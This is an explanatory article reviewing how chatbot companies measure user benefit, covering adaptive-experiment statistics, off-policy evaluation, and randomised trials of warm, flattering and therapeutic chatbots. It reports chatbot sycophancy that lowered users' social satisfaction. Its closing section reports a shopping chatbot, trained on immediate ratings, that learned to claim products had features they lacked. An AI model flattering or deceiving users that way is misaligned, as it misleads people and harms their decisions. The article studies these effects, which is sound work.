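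This method also works if all success rates drift between batches, for instance as exams approach, as long as the difference between the options stays the same. The algorithm must keep trying both options, and when the rates don't drift, the method is slightly less likely than the best alternative to detect a real difference. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists some alternatives that reweight the data or correct the bias, all of which take account of how the algorithm assigned the options.

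Not every adaptive study needs such a correction. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) found no systematic shortfall in coverage due to adaptivity in its simulations. But the rules it tested include Neyman allocation, which assigns more users to the option with noisier results, regardless of which option is doing better. The risk of a shortfall is greater when a system assigns more users to the option that is doing better.

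### Many prompts from the same person

Confidence intervals can also be too narrow when the data contain fewer independent observations than rows. This can happen without an adaptive algorithm, as in Meta's test of heart reactions. Han and colleagues treated each of the million prompts per version as independent and calculated a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version's 9.7% lift, with a p-value of 0.034.

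Prompts from one user are unlikely to be independent, since some people leave hearts often and many never do. As with groups of similar people, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large, where *m* is now the number of prompts per user and *ρ* the correlation between two prompts from the same user. The following calculation rests on two assumed values, neither of which comes from Meta:

- each user sent 10 prompts;
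- the correlation within a user was 0.1.

The variance is then 1.9 times as large and the standard error 1.38 times as large. The p-value rises to about 0.12, and the interval now includes zero, running from −2.7% to 22.1%.

A correlation of 0.1 would arise if 1% of users gave hearts to a tenth of the replies they received and nobody else gave any, which may be too extreme. With 10 prompts per user, though, a correlation of about 0.02 is enough to push the p-value above 0.05. This would arise if 5% of users gave all the hearts, to one in 50 of the replies they received. If some users sent far more prompts than others, an even smaller correlation would be enough.

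The evidence for the aggressive version's 28% lift is much stronger, with a p-value of about 0.00002 under the same two assumptions. Meta could settle the question for both versions by calculating each user's rate of heart reactions and measuring how much these rates vary.

### When one user's data change another user's replies

An algorithm that pools data across users also makes their records depend on each other. If Ana responds well to warm replies in the first week, the algorithm may send Ben warmer replies in the second. Ben's record then depends partly on Ana's, even if they have never met. Pooling can distort comparisons between versions in an A/B test, and it affects the margin of error even when there is only one version.

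Developers pool data across users because each person supplies so little. Oralytics, an app that sends messages encouraging people to brush their teeth, had only 140 occasions per participant to learn when a message helps. In simulations its developers ran later, the average brushing score was 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 when the app learned separately for each person, according to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). The developers concluded that pooling was worthwhile, but a gain of about half a per cent is small if the main purpose of a study is to measure an effect.

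The usual standard error reflects how much users differ from each other under the policy that the algorithm happened to learn. It leaves out the fact that a new group of users would have taught the algorithm a different policy, changing everyone's replies at once. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, add this missing part. For a single estimated effect, the usual variance is proportional to the average of *ψ<sub>i</sub>*², where *ψ<sub>i</sub>* is user *i*'s direct contribution to the error. The corrected variance uses

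the average of (*ψ<sub>i</sub>* + *c<sub>i</sub>*)²,

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the user's indirect contribution. It combines how far that user's data moved the policy with how sensitive the final estimate is to such a move.

Zhang and colleagues tested the correction in simulations where a treatment's results depended on how often a person had recently received it. Neither the algorithm nor the analyst's model accounted for this. When the dependence was strong and the algorithm reacted sharply to new data, the usual 95% intervals for 500 users contained the true value only 45.9% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it 95.25% of the time. In the mildest case, the usual intervals contained it 93.3% of the time. Adding users didn't help in the worst case, where the usual intervals had contained the true value more often with 50 users (54.85%) than with 500.

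The correction applies only if the algorithm never stops trying any option and its choices change smoothly as the data change. An invented example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a study bot can start a session with a quiz. In week 1 the quiz makes no difference on average. In week 2 the bot gives it to 90% of students if those who had it in week 1 did slightly better than the rest, and to 10% if they did slightly worse. In week 3 a random half of students get a quiz. It adds 2 marks for students who had no quiz in week 2 and lowers scores by 2 marks for those who did, because they are tired of quizzes.

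If 90% of students had a quiz in week 2, the average effect in week 3 is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6 marks. If 10% did, it is +1.6. Having a million students wouldn't change this, because a tiny lead in week 1 would still determine whether 90% or 10% had a quiz in week 2. Two teams could run the same huge study and reach opposite conclusions, each with a very narrow confidence interval. With a smooth rule, a tiny lead would have produced a split close to 50–50, and both teams would have found an effect near zero.

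Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) prove in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* that common estimates of an effect can be positive in a fixed share of repeated trials and negative in another fixed share, however many people take part. This can happen with popular algorithms when people's responses change over time or the model of those responses is wrong, and both are likely with chatbots.

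### Judging a new version from an old version's logs

Companies would like to know how a new version would do before any user sees it. Importance weighting estimates this from the logs of an old version. Conversations in which the old version happened to reply as the new one would get more weight, and the others get less. If *b* is the old policy and *π* the new one, the estimate for *n* logged conversations is

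(1/*n*) × the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>*,

where *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the result of conversation *i*. Its weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the product, over all turns *t*, of *π*(*A<sub>t</sub>* | *S<sub>t</sub>*) / *b*(*A<sub>t</sub>* | *S<sub>t</sub>*), the new policy's probability of the logged reply divided by the old policy's.

Suppose each conversation has one reply. The old version sends a warm reply 80% of the time and a plain one 20% of the time, while the new version would send each half the time. Warm replies get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and plain ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If warm replies solve 60% of problems and plain ones 70%, the logged success rate is 62%. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 60% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 70% = 65%, the success rate the new version would achieve.

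The method doesn't need a model of how users respond. The probability of a user's next message depends on the conversation so far, so it is the same under both policies and cancels out. But the company needs the old policy's probabilities, and as Gazi and colleagues note, most results in this area assume that these are known. For a language model, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments). A company that didn't record these can recompute them only if it kept the exact model, its settings and the full text the model was given for each reply. If another system then picked the best of several replies, the model's own probability is the wrong one to use. And if the old version would never have given a certain reply, weighting can't make up for the missing data on that reply.

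Long conversations cause a further problem because the weights multiply. In the example, the average weight is 1 but the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.56. If every turn involves the same choice, independently of the others, the average squared weight after *L* turns is 1.5625<sup>*L*</sup>. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of logged conversations by this figure gives the number of conversations with the new version that would be equally informative:

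| Turns | Average squared weight | A million logged conversations are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 640,000 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 107,000 |
| 10 | 87 | 11,500 |
| 20 | 7,500 | 130 |
| 30 | 650,000 | 1.5 |

After 30 turns, a few conversations with very large weights determine the result. The problem can be much worse for real replies than for this choice between two styles. If two models differ only a little on each token, with an average squared weight of 1.05 per token, the average squared weight for a single 200-token reply is already about 17,000.

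Analysts can cap the weights, which makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias. They can also use a doubly robust estimate, which starts from a model's predicted result for the new version and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. In large samples, this estimate is accurate if either the model or the probabilities are correct.

*Post Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Syrgkanis and Zhan, 2023) estimates the effect of each stage separately, working backwards from the last, which avoids multiplying the weights. This requires that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that each stage's effect follows a simple formula. In one of the paper's models, the guarantee also holds only if the system reduces its experimentation slowly enough. For conversations of 20 turns, the rate of experimentation after a million conversations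 would have to be at least half the initial rate, which is more experimentation on users than most companies would want.

### What remains unsolved

The January 2026 survey by Gazi and colleagues describes inference after pooled learning as a new and "thorny" area. No single method yet detects effects well, tolerates wrong models and works for a wide range of algorithms. It is also unclear which practical algorithms, including those that combine pooled learning with adjustments for each person, give results that would hold up in a repeated study.

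Some algorithms may never settle on a policy. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that this can happen with LinUCB, a popular algorithm that assumes a linear relationship between a user's situation and the result. If the true relationship is more complicated, LinUCB's choices can keep changing and undermine any later analysis. Another approach is to build a simulator from the data and run the algorithm in it many times to see how much the results vary. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) proves that this gives valid intervals, but so far only for algorithms that choose among a fixed set of options without considering the user's situation, whereas a chatbot's replies depend almost entirely on that situation.

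Researchers also don't know how much immediate benefit a system should give up to make its data more useful later. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, kept its chances of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1 so that researchers could study the effects afterwards. Gazi and colleagues think this probably made the app less effective for the people using it at the time. Most of the theory on this trade-off covers single decisions, and the survey lists extending it to longer sequences of decisions as an open problem.

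## Randomised trials that measure users outside the chat

Researchers can avoid most of these errors by finalising the chatbot before the trial, randomly assigning users to different versions, and asking them about their lives as well as the replies. Several large trials have done this since 2025. Most use questionnaires to measure outcomes such as loneliness, mood or satisfaction, so they still rely on self-reports, but these reports are about users' lives rather than the chatbot.

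### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most detailed evidence comes from two trials by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its user. A "relationship-seeking" chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and gradually tells the user more about itself.

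The researchers could have set the intensity with written instructions, but users can talk a chatbot out of those. They used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it picks the next word. From about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, the researchers calculated another list of numbers, *v*, that makes warm replies more likely when added at a certain layer. The model then works with

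activation + *λv*,

where *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = 1 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, is very warm, at 0 it is unchanged, and at −1 it is cold and formal. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. A strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, to conversations about either personal matters or government policy, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the warm versions (*λ* above 0) with the cold ones (*λ*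 below 0) in the main trial.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100), first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (95% interval −1.9 to 2.3) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks, in standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
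| Social health after four weeks, in standard deviations | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold versions' ratings rose by 0.19. Over 19 sessions, the gap closed by 0.36 × 19 = 6.8 points. If a company had tested each version for only one session, its estimate of the warm versions' lead would have been almost three times the actual lead a month later.

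Ratings of helpfulness were much less misleading. Warm and cold versions received nearly the same ratings throughout the month, so a company that had asked about helpfulness in the first session would have had little reason to prefer the warm versions.

However, one measure of attachment, sadness at the end of each week's conversations, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be a reaction to the study ending. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which psychologists also see in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate that warm versions add one such person for every 23 users. That estimate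 is only borderline significant (one-sided p = 0.025).

The trials found no clear difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions, and any average difference was probably smaller than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so chatbot use itself could still have an effect. The result is also weak evidence about people who are already unwell or who chat for hours a day.

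People who discussed personal matters initially found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy, but after four weeks their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the policy group's (0.01 to 0.11). The policy group was also doing slightly better than people in the single-conversation trial, while the personal group was doing about the same as them. If that comparison is fair, daily conversations about personal matters did no harm but lacked the small benefit of conversations about policy. People weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, though, so the evidence for this is weaker.

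The 11-point lead is also larger than most companies could expect from making their chatbot friendlier, because it is the gap between warm versions and deliberately cold ones, and most commercial chatbots are already fairly warm. On the study's warmth scale, the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of 0.28. Engagement and attachment peaked at about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less.

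### Flattery and other people

Warmth and flattery often occur together. On tests of sycophancy, the steered Llama model scored 37% at the coldest setting tested and 89% at the warmest. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their three-week trial, 1,364 American adults had a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

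All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions. The model also revised each of the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any remaining praise. This makes the comparison easier to interpret than the one in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment on flattering advice, where the non-flattering chatbot criticised people.

People consistently found the flattering chatbot more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent about as much time with others, and didn't feel significantly more or less understood by them. The researchers found no difference in emotional well-being between users of the three chatbots. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to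 continue with the flattering one.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, so the effect across all conversations may be smaller. The satisfaction question was in the weekly surveys, but people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The trial therefore shows that flattery lowered satisfaction compared with a neutral chatbot, but not whether the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction compared with having none.

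People may find a reply helpful because it agrees with them, so asking about helpfulness would not have revealed the problem here, although it might have with warmth. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked the 500 people why they had chosen a particular chatbot, those who chose the flattering one mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Asking people to compare several chatbots may therefore separate usefulness from pleasantness better than asking them to rate a single chatbot.

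### Advice that people follow

A chatbot can influence what people do without making them better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also been given tips.

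The extra influence brought no measurable benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was close to zero (−0.02 on the researchers' combined score, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04).

Without the hobby group, the advice would have looked much more effective. People who said they had followed it scored about one point higher on a 5-point scale, when asked whether it had made them feel better, than people who hadn't. Their well-being had also improved more. But both differences also appeared among people given tips about their hobbies, and the link between following the tips and improved well-being was, if anything, stronger. People who act on advice may be more motivated to change their lives anyway, or may tell researchers what they think the researchers expect to hear.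 A company that surveyed only its own users could easily mistake these differences for an effect of the advice.

The hobby conversation may itself have done people some good, so the trial doesn't show that advice is useless. Three weeks is also too short for the benefits of a new job or a better relationship to appear. The advice was probably safer than usual, because a filter checked every reply and replaced any that seemed harmful.

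Giving the chatbot background information about the user slightly raised both the share who followed its advice (from 73.6% to 77.7%) and well-being at follow-up (by 0.05). Even so, people who got personalised advice ended up no better off than the hobby group.

In a trial described by the University of Oxford, nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. The press release *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, published by Scimex, says that language models may not help the public make better decisions in such situations, even though some score very highly on medical exams. The scenarios were invented, so the trial measured people's judgement and not their health. It is still a stricter test than a user rating, because a wrong decision counts as wrong even if the user enjoyed the conversation.

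### Longer chats and growing familiarity

Time spent chatting is no better as a measure of benefit. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

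People used the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for text. After adjustment for how long they had used the chatbot, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it at the end than people who typed. This result is hard to interpret because the voice itself affected how long people chatted, so the adjustment removes part of its effect. If longer chats make people lonelier, a voice that lengthens them is worse overall than the adjusted figures suggest.

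People who chatted for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But they chose how long to chat, so the trial can't show which came first. Over the four weeks, average loneliness fell slightly and people socialised less. Fang and colleagues point out that because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, they can't rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause of either change.

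A chatbot's ratings can also rise just because people get used to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial of personalisation, in which participants asked a chatbot for advice about relationships every day. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey the participant had filled in, and a third had no information about them. In all three groups, people found the chatbot more useful and competent, and felt closer to it, with each session. Personalisation didn't significantly change any of these trends.

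The loss of dissatisfied users can't explain the rise in ratings, because the analysis covers only the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed an attention check. People who grew to like the chatbot may still have been more likely to finish. Either way, a company that introduced memory on the first day and compared that day's ratings with the fifth day's would have seen an improvement that memory hadn't caused.

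The same trial found a possible harm outside the chat. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the survey summary. They suggest that a chatbot working from a file of personal data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. That is plausible, but the trial wasn't designed to test it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so something else could have caused the drop in comfort between the before and after measurements.

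### Mental health chatbots and waiting lists

The most favourable evidence comes from trials of chatbots built to improve mental health. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials in adolescents and young adults. Across the 21 trials that measured distress and reported enough data, chatbots reduced it by 0.35 standard deviations compared with control groups (0.24 to 0.46). If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person given a chatbot has about a 60% chance of being less distressed than a randomly chosen person in a control group, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect. Depression fell by 0.43 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.37, while life satisfaction and well-being rose by 0.12.

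These gains are worthwhile, but they depend on what the chatbot was compared with. Many control groups got nothing during the trial or were on a waiting list. People given a chatbot also get attention, daily reminders and a reason to expect improvement, and any of these might help. In trials with an active control group, such as one receiving its usual treatment, the difference wasn't significant. Chatbots may be about as good as the alternatives, or there may be too little data to tell.

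Dropout is another weakness. In 17 of the 31 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group left early, which can inflate the results just as departing users can inflate a company's ratings. Where they could, Feng and colleagues used intention-to-treat results, which count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. They also found signs that small trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, although a standard correction barely changed the estimate.

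Most of these chatbots also worked very differently from ChatGPT. Eighteen followed fixed rules, ten picked replies from a database, and only three generated their own text. The estimated effect of generative chatbots on depression was large but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Therabot is a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. CTBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. For four weeks, they prompted the chatbot group daily to use it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among people with depression, and that users trusted Therabot about as much as they would a therapist.

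The 51% is a before-and-after figure, so some of it may be regression to the mean. The waiting list is a fairer comparison, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that people offered Therabot did better than those on the waiting list for all three kinds of symptom. This is good evidence that offering Therabot helps more than offering nothing for a month. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the conversations and how much from the prompts and the expectation of getting better.

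Benefits seem to be smaller for people who aren't ill. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app, on American students. The six-week trial had 486 students at three institutions and used a waiting list as the control, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025). Students with the app did slightly better on positive mood, loneliness (p = 0.038) and belonging (p = 0.030). The benefit was mainly in positive feelings, whereas Feng and colleagues found less distress and no clear gain in positive feelings. The difference may be because most of the students had little distress to begin with.

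Comparing a therapy chatbot with both a general chatbot and no chatbot would be more informative. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used this design in a pilot, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But a trial with about 60 people per group can reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the average effect in the meta-analysis.

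### A system trained on its users' moods

Few of these trials tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot on user feedback. Kirk and colleagues steered their model with examples that other models had written, and Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions. Most chatbots in the meta-analysis followed scripts. The trials with GPT-4o are a partial exception, because OpenAI reportedly trained that model on users' choices between replies. But all the chatbots in those trials had the same training, so comparing the groups can't show what the training did.

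Meta's test of heart reactions varied the amount of feedback training, but it measured hearts, not how users were doing. The case against feedback metrics therefore combines studies showing that training on feedback can make a chatbot more cheerful or flattering with others showing that people enjoy such a chatbot without being better off. The combined effect could be smaller than the trials suggest, because an instruction to agree with users may produce more flattery than ordinary training does.

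StayWell, a 60-day mental health programme by text message, tested feedback training directly. It isn't a chatbot that writes its own replies, but it did learn from its users. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, divided participants into three groups at random:

- In the adaptive group, an algorithm chose each day's message from six kinds of tip, such as doing something enjoyable or getting enough sleep, or chose to send none. It also chose the time of day.
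- In the random group, chance made these choices.
- The control group got no tips.

Every day, people in all three groups got a text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. The algorithm used each person's answers to learn which messages raised that person's rating. The trial measured outcomes outside the chat with standard questionnaires on depression (scored 0 to 24) and anxiety (scored 0 to 21), before and after the programme.

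| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score, start and end | 11.52 → 8.38 | 10.89 → 8.39 | 10.91 → 8.25 |
| Anxiety score, start and end | 10.56 → 7.62 | 9.81 → 7.71 | 9.95 → 7.77 |
| Mood questions answered | 74% | 76% | 81% |

Symptoms fell by about a quarter in every group. The adaptive group improved most, but the differences between groups weren't significant for depression (p = 0.234) and narrowly missed significance for anxiety (p = 0.053). The adaptive group's raw anxiety score fell by 0.76 points more than the control group's, but it started 0.61 points higher and ended only 0.15 points lower. A fair estimate of the benefit, allowing for the different starting points, would be between 0.15 and 0.76 points.

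The researchers used reply rates as a measure of engagement, and by that measure the control group did best. Its members answered significantly more of the mood questions than members of either other group, perhaps because they got fewer texts. Yet their symptoms improved about as much as those of the other groups.

It is unclear why the algorithm didn't help more. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that it had too little data, because it learned separately for each person. Six kinds of tip and three times of day make 18 combinations, and someone who answered 74% of the questions gave about 44 ratings, or roughly two per combination. The reward may also have been too short-term, since the mood question came three hours after the tip. Advice to sort out a quarrel could worsen someone's mood that afternoon and still help by the end of the month. The paper doesn't compare mood ratings between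 the groups, so it is also unclear whether the algorithm raised the ratings it was designed to raise.

The researchers think the control group may have improved because being asked about their mood every day was a treatment in itself. Regression to the mean could also explain much of the improvement, since depression scores fell by 29% among people who started with at least moderate symptoms and by only 8% among those with milder ones. Without an untreated group, the trial can't separate the two explanations.

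A coding error also kept some people in the adaptive group from getting the messages the algorithm should have sent, and the researchers removed 97 of these people. Unless the error affected people at random, the groups may no longer be fully comparable.

The algorithm may have helped one subgroup. Among the 403 people with mild depression symptoms or none, scores fell by 1.18 points more in the adaptive group than in the random group (0.10 to 2.26). The paper's discussion describes this as an advantage over both other groups, but the only significant difference it reports is with the random group. The researchers looked at this subgroup after a disappointing main result, and it was one of four they checked. Four independent checks would have nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one significant result even if the algorithm had no effect. A new trial that recruited only people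 with mild symptoms could test whether the benefit is real.

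## Study designs that separate the effect from the feedback loop

StayWell's algorithm could have raised people's mood ratings just by sending messages a few hours before they usually feel good. This timing would have done little to change their answers to the separate symptom questionnaires, which weren't used to train the algorithm.

Chatbot companies can also keep a measure of success out of training. They can combine this with designs that deal with other parts of the feedback loop, such as who gets counted and who decides to use the chatbot.

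### Reserving an outcome

A study can measure an outcome outside the chatbot and keep it out of training. That outcome then has no effect on the chatbot's next policy, so training cannot teach the chatbot to raise it without helping users.

The protection ends once the company starts to optimise the outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One expert gave an example of this "metric gaming". In past experiments, changes that raised engagement on day 7 might also have raised it on day 60. If a team then tries to raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, engagement on day 7 goes up but no longer predicts engagement on day 60.

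Retesting the winning version on new users doesn't always correct an overstated effect. Suppose a tutoring company tests eight versions of its bot and keeps the one whose students get the best exam marks. That version may have won because it was best at guessing which questions would come up. New students would benefit from the same guesses without understanding the subject any better, so the second test would also overstate how much the bot teaches. The company needs a different measure, such as marks in the next course.

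Reserving an outcome for evaluation has a drawback, because the best measure of benefit is often also the best thing to train on. A company that reserves its exam data and trains on thumbs-ups will have a reliable evaluation of a worse tutor. It would do better to train on this year's exam marks and reserve a later outcome. It can also occasionally use a reserved outcome to block a harmful release, which creates much less selection pressure than using it to rank twenty candidates every month.

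### Holdouts that include people who have left

In a long-term holdout, the company randomly assigns some users to keep an old version of the chatbot, or to go without it, for months. If the company freezes the old version, user feedback can't change it. The company surveys everyone it originally assigned, including people who no longer use the product, so the survey average doesn't rise just because dissatisfied users leave.

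A holdout group without the chatbot is used to measure the chatbot's effect on users, while a holdout group on a frozen version is used to measure the effect of later updates. Sigerson and colleagues point out that when one group keeps getting updates, the comparison measures the combined effect of the whole sequence, and it is hard to tell how much each update contributed. A frozen chatbot also goes out of date. If it doesn't have this year's tax rules, some of the new version's lead will come from newer facts and not from feedback training.

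The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If *d* is that effect in standard deviations, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For *d* = 0.1, *n* is about 1,570 per group. Halving the effect to 0.05 quadruples *n* to about 6,280. If only 80% of people answer the final survey, the company would need to start with about 1,960 per group to detect an effect of 0.1. Surveying people at the start as well can reduce the number needed. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the starting score removes 36% of the variance, and about 1,000 complete answers per group are enough.

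Researchers can also create a group without AI by asking existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and both groups answered the same surveys. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity rather than company. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028), and the 14-day group also reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state or time spent working.

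Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. A chatbot's ratings couldn't show this loss of contact with other people, because an excellent recipe from ChatGPT can still replace a phone call to someone's mother.

The p-value understates the uncertainty in this result. In the 14-day group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Money may be part of the reason, since the bonus for full compliance was $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group. Assuming the people missing from the 14-day group resembled those who answered, the effect would disappear if the people missing from the one-day group were about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who answered (0.257 × 0.39 = 0.10). That would be a large difference, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results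 when they reweighted the data for dropout. But participants also knew which group they were in, and they had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people who value it most.

Facebook has run a much longer holdout, in which a random group of users saw no adverts in their feeds for nine years. Collis explains in a presentation of the study that the platform keeps such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) measured how much users valued Facebook by offering them money to give it up. Among 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in this value between those with and without adverts. The measure doesn't depend on clicks, so it is a good outside outcome. But the study covers only Facebook users, so it would miss anyone the adverts had driven away.

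*SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that companies often run a holdout for a long time and then end it without learning anything. It recommends using a holdout only to answer a clear question, such as whether people will respond differently to a feature over time.

### Asking at random and asking later

Most ratings come from people who chose to give one. Sharma and colleagues note that this can distort trends as well as averages. As a chatbot improves, fewer people complain about basic mistakes, so conversations with other problems make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they are no more common overall.

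A company can instead pick conversations at random and ask those users for a rating, but users still choose whether to answer. The trial described in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomized whether patients were offered a chatbot before each of 12,498 online medical appointments. Patients could choose whether to answer the survey, which got 640 responses from the group offered the chatbot and 789 from the other group, so the researchers treat its results with caution. They also had records of treatment and spending, which don't depend on who answers a survey.

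One remedy for nonresponse is to make a much greater effort to reach a small random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose 20% of users answer a request for feedback, and 80% of those who answer say the chatbot helped. The company then phones 200 of the others, reaches nearly all, and finds that only 50% were helped. The estimate for everyone is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%. The phone calls provide data on the missing users, so the company doesn't need the assumption about them that reweighting the original answers would require.

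The timing of feedback also matters. Someone who asks for advice about a job offer can say at once whether the reply was clear, but not whether taking the job was a good idea. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much timing matters with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase turned out. Language models played the customers and simulated the outcomes during training.

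The researchers then tested the two versions on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Version trained on immediate ratings | Version trained on later ratings |
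|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ, and slightly favour the version that misled people. The later ratings favour the other version by more than a point. In the training examples, the version trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

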